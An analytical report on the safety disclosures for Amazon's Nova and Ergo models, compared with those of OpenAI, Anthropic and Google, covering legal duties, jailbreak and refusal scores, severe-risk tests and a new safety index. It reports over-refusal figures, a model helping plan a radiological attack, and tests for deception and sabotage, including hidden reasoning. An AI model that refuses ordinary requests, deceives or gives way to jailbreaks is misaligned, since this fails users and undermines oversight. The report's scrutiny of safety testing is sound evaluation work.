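Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish a transparency report on their websites before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Each report must include basic facts, such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses.

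Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and any other steps they took under their safety framework. A company can put this in a system card or model card instead of a separate document. It may redact material to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why.

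For a covered model, Amazon therefore could not wait 56 days unless it had already published the summaries elsewhere, such as in the service card. Nova 2 Lite launched 30 days before the law took effect, so the duty did not apply to that launch, whatever the model's size.

Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A commercial preview of a covered model might therefore require a transparency report immediately, even though Amazon's own promise would not apply until general availability.

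The law probably doesn't cover Ergo, because its training seems to have used less computing power than the law's limit. Amazon says in the announcement that Ergo's base model beats other companies' models at predicting code "with much less training compute". This marketing claim gives no total, but it also suggests that Ergo is below the limit.

Amazon had no duty under SB 53 to publish its risk results at launch if Ergo is below the limit. If Ergo is above it, Amazon could comply by including the required summaries in the service card. The lack of a Framework report in early December is therefore not evidence that Amazon broke the law.

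European regulators may know more than the public. Under the EU's Code of Practice, which Amazon signed, a company gives the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk around the time it puts the model on the market. The company has to publish a summary only if that is necessary to deal with the risks. If Ergo counts as such a model, Amazon may already have given the AI Office the results that it publicly called "upcoming".

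### Amazon's position on testing before release

In September 2026, days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more oversight of AI development, an Amazon spokesperson told Reuters that the company does not see "a choice between progress and safety." Amazon said that models should be released when they are ready and safe, and that there are risks if companies do not do this collectively. It did not ask the industry to slow down.

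In the statement, Amazon made a commitment about testing but not about publication. It could release Ergo less than eleven weeks later and publish the results in January without breaking that commitment, provided the tests were complete and the results were good. Outsiders can't check either condition until the report appears.

Moore (2026) reported in *'Get the foundation right'* on 24 November that Matt Garman, the head of AWS, had argued that AI safety can't rely on an "emergency brake" and had urged companies to deploy AI boldly. A week later, Amazon released Ergo, a model that has no such brake once someone has downloaded it. If safety has to come from the foundation, as Garman argued, the tests before release are the part of it that outsiders most need to see.

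Garman was mainly addressing businesses that use AI agents. According to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026), he also wrote that an agent should have no more permissions than the employee it works for. That is sound advice, and AWS sells tools for following it. But those tools help customers protect themselves, while the Framework addresses users who want to cause harm.

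Stephen Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, told Observer that it is important for the industry and Western allies "to not overly constrain model production". Under the Framework, Schmidt is one of the three people who must receive any result above a threshold. His remark places him closer to Amazon's commercial side than his title might suggest, but it was about public policy and is not fair evidence that he would approve a dangerous model.

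Anthropic and OpenAI published proposals for much stricter rules on 30 November, the day before Ergo's release. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, describes both proposals. Amodei suggested mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and government authority to block a release. OpenAI's leaders wanted developers to prove that their safeguards work before moving to the next level of capability. Under rules like these, Amazon might have had to show its results to an auditor or official before it posted the weights.

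David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, objected that start-ups, unlike large companies, can't absorb the cost of such rules. That objection does not apply to Amazon, which had already paid for the tests. The company could support its September statement by including the end date of each severe-risk test in the Ergo report.

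## How much the safety reports disclose at the four companies

Amazon's reports on Nova contain test results, including some that embarrass the company. But they leave out several kinds of results that OpenAI and Anthropic usually publish, mainly on jailbreaks, deception, and what a model can do without its safeguards.

### Ten models on one checklist

The fairest rivals to use in this comparison are those Amazon chose itself. In the Nova Premier technical report, Amazon compares the model with others in "its intelligence tier", including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 but no Google model. Amazon compares Nova 2 Lite with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

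Ergo is harder to match with a comparable model. The closest precedent is gpt-oss, since OpenAI also released its weights and published its safety results. Claude Opus 4.5 represents the closed flagship models. It was a year old when Ergo came out, so it is an easier standard than the closed models in Amazon's own comparison.

In the table, "Yes" means the company published results. "Some" means the results cover only part of the subject, appear outside the main reports, or mostly concern a larger model in the same family. "No" means the company published no results, even if it says it ran the test. "Refusals" covers refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, "attacks" covers jailbreaks and prompt injection, and "alignment" covers deception, sabotage and similar behavior. A "Yes" under "failures" means the company reported at least one result that reflects badly on the model.

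| Model | Pages on safety | Refusals | Attacks | Severe risks | Safeguards off | Alignment | Named outside testers | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nova Premier** | About 2, plus a Framework report | Some | Some | Yes | No | Some | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Dozens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | Dozens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
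| **Nova 2 Lite** | About 3, plus 8 in a Framework report | Some | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Dozens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes | Some | Yes |
| GPT-5 Mini | Dozens, shared with GPT-5 | Some | Yes | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | A few, plus a shared technical report | Some | Yes | Some | Unclear | Some | No | Yes |
| **Ergo** | Four paragraphs | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
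| gpt-oss | Dozens | Some | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Over 100 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A few of the "Some" entries are judgment calls that another reader might code differently. The page counts leave out AWS's service cards, which are web pages. The row for Ergo covers only the launch announcement, so the service card may fill some of the gaps.

Amazon's disclosure for the two Nova models is strong on severe risks. Amazon gives Nova 2 Lite's own scores on weapons and hacking benchmarks, whereas Google's published case for Gemini 2.5 Flash relies heavily on tests of the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro. Amazon also reports failures. Its disclosure is weakest on attacks, safeguards and alignment, which would show readers how a model responds when someone tries to misuse it and how it might misbehave on its own.

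### GPT-4.5 and Nova Premier compared

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, two months before Amazon released Nova Premier. Amazon reports that GPT-4.5 was clearly better at graduate-level science questions, scoring 71.4% on GPQA Diamond against Premier's 57.1%. Premier was slightly better at fixing software, scoring 42.4% on SWE-bench Verified against 38.0%. GPT-4.5 was probably the stronger model overall, but the two were close enough to need the same kind of safety report.

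OpenAI reported in its system card that GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe answers to 99% of the harmful requests in its standard test, but complied with only 71% of the harmless ones. From these figures, customers can see how much usefulness OpenAI gave up for caution. Amazon also tested Premier on harmless prompts, using the non-toxic part of WildChat, but did not publish the result.

The difference is clearest for jailbreaks, because both companies used the same benchmark, StrongReject. OpenAI's version of the score counts only the most effective tenth of jailbreak techniques for each harmful prompt. GPT-4.5 scored 0.34 out of 1, while OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1 scored 0.87. On a separate set of jailbreaks written by people, GPT-4.5 scored 0.99. A customer could conclude that casual attempts would nearly always fail but a persistent attacker would often succeed.

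Amazon also ran StrongReject on Premier while building the model, "to ensure consistent strength in performance". It gives no score, so readers cannot tell whether Premier's result was closer to GPT-4.5's or o1's. The technical report also does not mention the two outside evaluations that Amazon wrote up separately.

OpenAI rated GPT-4.5's severe risks on a scale with several levels, judging them medium for weapons and persuasion and low for cyberattacks and acting autonomously. Amazon's Framework has only one threshold per area, so Amazon could report only that Premier was below it. OpenAI also broke down the model's results on hacking challenges by difficulty. GPT-4.5 solved 53% of the high-school challenges, 16% of the college ones and 2% of the professional ones. Amazon reported that Premier solved one in 40 unguided Cybench challenges, which gives a rough idea of its level, but filters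 and refusals may have lowered its score. OpenAI ran its capability tests on versions of GPT-4.5 from before and after safety training.

Amazon's report is the more candid one on biology. Nemesys's experts found that Premier directly answered 61% of the prompts it should have refused, and Amazon published that figure, which many companies would have left out.

To test for deception, OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 to Apollo Research, which checks whether models secretly pursue goals their users did not give them. Apollo judged the risk lower than with o1 but higher than with GPT-4o. METR looked for sabotage and strategic deception in Amazon's test records for Premier and saw none. But Amazon had designed those tests to measure research ability, and a model has little reason to deceive anyone while it is trying to speed up a training program, so this result is only weak evidence of how Premier would behave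 in other situations.

### What Amazon said on launch day

Amazon's technical reports on Premier and Nova 2 each contain about a page on severe risks. They list the benchmarks and testers and state that the model is below each threshold, but they give no scores and leave out the problems that Amazon disclosed later.

In the Premier report, Amazon concludes that deploying the model "does not pose an elevated security risk" from weapons or cyberattacks. This is a stronger claim than saying that Premier is below the threshold, because a model below the threshold can still make an attack somewhat easier. Ten weeks later, readers learned that Nemesys thought Premier routinely showed one of the abilities needed to cross the biological threshold. That assessment was hard to reconcile with Amazon's launch-day claim.

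The wording on Nova 2 is more cautious. Amazon writes that "while we continue our assessments", its current work with Nemesys indicated that the models were below the weapons threshold. The assessment was therefore unfinished when Amazon wrote the launch report, which does not mention that Nova 2 Lite helped people plan a radiological attack. Nemesys may not have found this yet, in which case Amazon may have strengthened the filters only after customers had started using the model.

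Continuing to test after a launch is good practice, and Amazon may have had enough evidence by then to satisfy the Framework. But it should have said which parts of the assessment were unfinished. A customer who read "does not pose an elevated security risk" in December could not have known that the largest human study might still change that conclusion.

The same report shows that Amazon tested the more capable Nova 2 models. Amazon evaluated Lite, Pro and Omni under the Framework, with "detailed testing" of Lite and Pro, and brought in outside assessors for both. It therefore has results for Nova 2 Pro comparable to those it published for Lite. Publishing the Pro results would require writing and review, but little or no new testing.

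### Results that Amazon probably already has

Amazon could fill other gaps from work it has already done. It hired an outside firm to compare images from Nova 2 Omni and rival models on 1,000 prompts, which tested things like lettering, physics and human figures. If a content filter stopped either model from producing an image, Amazon dropped that prompt from the comparison.

That was a reasonable way to compare picture quality. But the prompts were presumably harmless, so the number of them Amazon dropped because of Omni's filters would be a simple measure of how often Omni refuses ordinary requests. Amazon could have published that number beside the same figure for each rival.

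The gap on deception is more serious. Amazon has not published Nova's score on D-REX, the deceptive-reasoning benchmark it helped create. Satyapriya Krishna is the first author of both the D-REX paper and the two Framework reports. The paper came out in September 2025, more than two months before Nova 2 Lite, yet the Framework report on that model does not mention the benchmark.

Nova 2 Lite needs such a test more than Premier did. It reasons at length before it answers, and Amazon hides that reasoning from customers, so they cannot catch the problem D-REX tests for. Anthropic's card for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model at a similar level, includes an assessment of the model's tendency to deceive or act against instructions.

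### Where Amazon discloses as much as its rivals or more

Amazon is unusually willing to name the firms that test its models. The Nova 2 report names nine, including METR and Nemesys. Google's reports on the Gemini 2.5 models describe outside testing but don't name the testers. Naming a firm is useful even if the report doesn't give its results, because journalists and customers then know whom to ask.

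Amazon's largest human study, Nemesys's work on Nova 2 Lite, was also far bigger than those its rivals described in 2025, with nearly 800 participants. Anthropic's trial with Claude Opus 4 used small groups, but Anthropic published the size of the effect. People with the model scored about 2.5 times as high on a bioweapons planning task as people with only the internet. If Amazon had published the effect size in its study, it would have had the best evidence of this kind from any of the four companies.

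Krishna and colleagues also print METR's statement on Nova 2 Lite verbatim, including METR's admission that it relied mainly on results Amazon had supplied. Amazon would have paraphrased the statement if it had only wanted an endorsement. The statement also covers the time between Amazon's first internal use of the model and its public release, which most developers' reports in 2025 left out. That period matters because a dangerous model could do harm inside a company before any outsider sees it.

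The descriptions of hacking attempts are another strength, because a security specialist can learn more from them than from an overall percentage. Krishna and colleagues explain, for example, that Nova 2 Lite completed all four parts of one web challenge on its own but needed a person to guide it through an exercise in analyzing network traffic. In two other challenges, it worked out how a program loaded its data but finished only three of the seven subtasks.

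Google discloses less than OpenAI or Anthropic in some respects. Its card for Gemini 2.5 Flash gave safety scores only as changes from the previous model. An early version broke Google's rules 4.1 percentage points more often in text and 9.6 points more often in responses to images, but the card didn't say how often it broke them overall. Google deserves credit for publishing a decline in safety. Still, Amazon's figure of "over 98% safe responses" is more useful to a customer, even though Amazon chose the prompts.

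### Ergo and gpt-oss

Amazon has disclosed much less about Ergo than about either Nova model. The launch announcement compares 13 models on 12 benchmarks, giving 156 capability scores. Amazon also reports separate results for code quality and very long-running tasks. The safety text, as eTeknix reproduces it, contains no scores.

Amazon reports Ergo's error in predicting code to four decimal places (0.1559, against 0.1564 for Kimi K3), but says only that Ergo "consistently" declines harmful requests. "Consistently" could mean 95% of the time or 99.9%, which is a large difference for an agent that handles thousands of tasks.

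OpenAI's card for gpt-oss shows what Amazon could have published. Besides refusal and jailbreak scores, it includes several poor results. The larger gpt-oss model gave false answers to 49% of questions in a test about public figures, and the smaller one to 53%. Both were worse than OpenAI's closed o4-mini at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's. The card is not complete either, because OpenAI did not report a test for deception.

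To assess severe risks, OpenAI retrained a version of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible and compared it with existing open-weight models. METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method.

Amazon's announcement already includes seven open-weight models besides Ergo, among them Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM 5.3. Running the same weapons and hacking tests on Ergo and the best two or three of these would show how much Ergo adds beyond them. If it adds very little, publishing that result would be Amazon's best argument for the release.

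### Whether weaker models need shorter reports

Amazon could argue that its reports are short because its models are less dangerous. A safety report costs money, especially if it requires a study with hundreds of people, and its benefit depends on how much harm the model could do. Most of Nova's customers are businesses with AWS accounts, so Amazon knows who they are and can cut them off, which it could not do with anonymous users of a free chatbot.

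Amazon's rivals accept part of this argument. Anthropic's card for Claude Haiku 4.5 is much shorter than the one it published two weeks earlier for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model. Google published only a brief card for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Readers would learn little from 150 pages on every small model, and they can miss an important result in the appendix of a long card.

The capability scores support the argument for only some risks. In Amazon's comparison, Nova 2 Lite is clearly weaker than Claude Haiku 4.5 at software work, scoring 53.6% to Haiku's 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified, so it is reasonable to expect Nova 2 Lite to pose less danger in hacking. But Nova 2 Lite is better at graduate-level science questions, scoring 79.6% to Haiku's 73.0% on GPQA Diamond. Weapons risks depend more on that kind of knowledge, so Amazon has no obvious reason to say less about them than Anthropic does.

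Amazon also presents its models as at or near the frontier. Krishna and colleagues call Nova 2 Lite "frontier-scale", and Amazon credits Nova 2 Pro with "frontier-level performance" on agent tasks. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* covers severe risks "unique to frontier AI models", so by testing Nova under it, Amazon treats Nova as a model that might pose such risks. Amazon calls Ergo a "frontier open-weights model" and "in the mix with the frontier". A company that markets its models this way can't fairly disclaim frontier status when someone asks for test results.

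These phrases are partly marketing, and the benchmark scores matter more. Ergo's scores are mixed. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, it scored 74.2, slightly above Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench Science, it scored 21.3, against 67.9 for GPT-6 Astra. Given these scores, a shorter section might be defensible for Ergo on biology, but not on hacking.

OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4.5 with its full set of tests, even though it first wrote in the card that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model. It later deleted that sentence. This shows that a company can publish a safety report for a model whether or not it labels the model as frontier. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, however, so it has not followed one rule either.

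The argument that a smaller model needs less reporting works best when a company has published a full report on the strongest model in the family, because readers can then assume that the smaller one is probably less dangerous. Google could rely on this argument for Gemini 2.5 Flash because it had reported on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Amazon instead published results for Nova 2 Lite and withheld those for Nova 2 Pro, so readers have no fuller report to supplement the short one.

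The argument about business customers is weaker than it looks. Many of these customers build products for the public, and a person who misuses a retailer's chatbot has no account with AWS. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell to businesses. Amazon itself sells Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 alongside Nova 2 Lite on Bedrock, where customers can compare the two models' prices but not their resistance to jailbreaks.

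The main problem with Amazon's reports is missing results, not their length. Amazon could keep them short and add half a page of numbers showing how often jailbreaks succeed, how often the model refuses harmless requests, how it scores with its filters off, and how large the radiological uplift was. Those four results would help readers more than another 50 pages of description.

### What outside researchers say about Amazon's transparency

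The best-known outside measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company gets a point for each one it satisfies. The indicators cover how a company builds a model, what the model is like, and how people use it, and only a small share of them concern safety testing.

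In the December 2025 edition, the four companies scored close together:

| Company | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| Amazon | 39 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| Average of 13 companies | 41 |

Amazon scored higher than OpenAI on the index, although OpenAI publishes far more about its safety tests. The index also counts disclosures about other subjects, such as data, labor and computing power, and OpenAI says little about these. IBM's score of 95 shows that developers can disclose more, so the other companies' low scores reflect their choices.

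The yes-or-no format also hides how much a company discloses. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* shows that Amazon earned the point for describing how it acquires training data with one clear sentence, which said that it licenses data, crawls for it, generates it synthetically and has people create or annotate it. A company that published a full list of its sources would get the same point, so the four-point gap between Amazon and OpenAI means little.

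The AI Accountability Lab's grading looks more closely at one document, the summary of Nova 2 Lite's training data that AWS publishes under the EU's AI Act. The lab evaluated it on 4 August 2026, a week after AWS had last updated it. The two overall grades of C+ conceal large differences between sections:

| Part of the summary | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| General information | 82% | 100% |
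| Private data sources | 78% | 100% |
| Public data sources | 51% | 44% |
| Data crawled from the web | 77% | 40% |
| Data from users | 45% | 50% |
| Synthetic and other data | 78% | 59% |
| Data processing | 80% | 79% |

The lab gave the summary full marks for consistency and about 90% for correctness, but only 60% for completeness. The summary's main fault was therefore missing information, which is also the main fault of AWS's safety reports. The sections on public and crawled data both scored zero for accessibility.

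The section of the EU's template relevant to safety is data processing, where companies describe how they remove illegal content. The lab scored that section at only 17% for completeness. A fuller answer might have shown whether Amazon filters dangerous material out of the training data, which is unclear from its technical reports.

### Independent safety tests

Amazon paid for most of the published outside safety tests of Nova. The testers can be honest, but Amazon decides which tests to announce. A tester avoids that problem by choosing the models, giving them all the same prompts and publishing every score.

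Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched a test of this kind on 1 December 2026, the day Amazon released Ergo. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index that combines five evaluations. Four adapt public tests, and the company developed the fifth to check whether refusals withstand common jailbreak techniques. The launch charts use data from 56 models. Readers can check the live leaderboard for scores on Ergo and any Nova models still on sale.

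The index deals directly with the gap in AWS's service cards. It gives each model harmful requests and harmless ones about the same kinds of harm, and combines the refusal rate on the first with the compliance rate on the second. Refusals count for more. Artificial Analysis calls the result a refusal-weighted mean. A simple version would be:

score = w × refusal rate + (1 − w) × compliance rate

Suppose, for illustration, that w is 0.6. A model that refused 98% of harmful requests and answered every harmless one would score 98.8. If it also refused every harmless request, it would score 58.8. AWS's published figure of over 98% safe responses for Nova 2 Lite is consistent with either case, although the prompts would differ.

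The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, so it leaves out bias, manipulation and most questions of privacy. It measures whether a model refuses, not whether its answer would help someone build a weapon, so it can't replace an uplift study. The companies behind the index's list of risks have their own interests. Nvidia and Microsoft helped develop the list, and both produce AI models. Alice and Gray Swan, which have tested Nova for Amazon, are among the supporting partners, but Amazon is not.

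Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but it runs open-weight models on its own machines without any safety classifiers. This is the right choice for Ergo because it tests the model as a malicious user would download it. A Nova model, however, would be tested with Amazon's filters in place. If Ergo scored lower than Nova 2 Lite, those filters might explain the whole difference, so the score would not show that Frontier Model Research had trained its model less carefully than the Nova team had.
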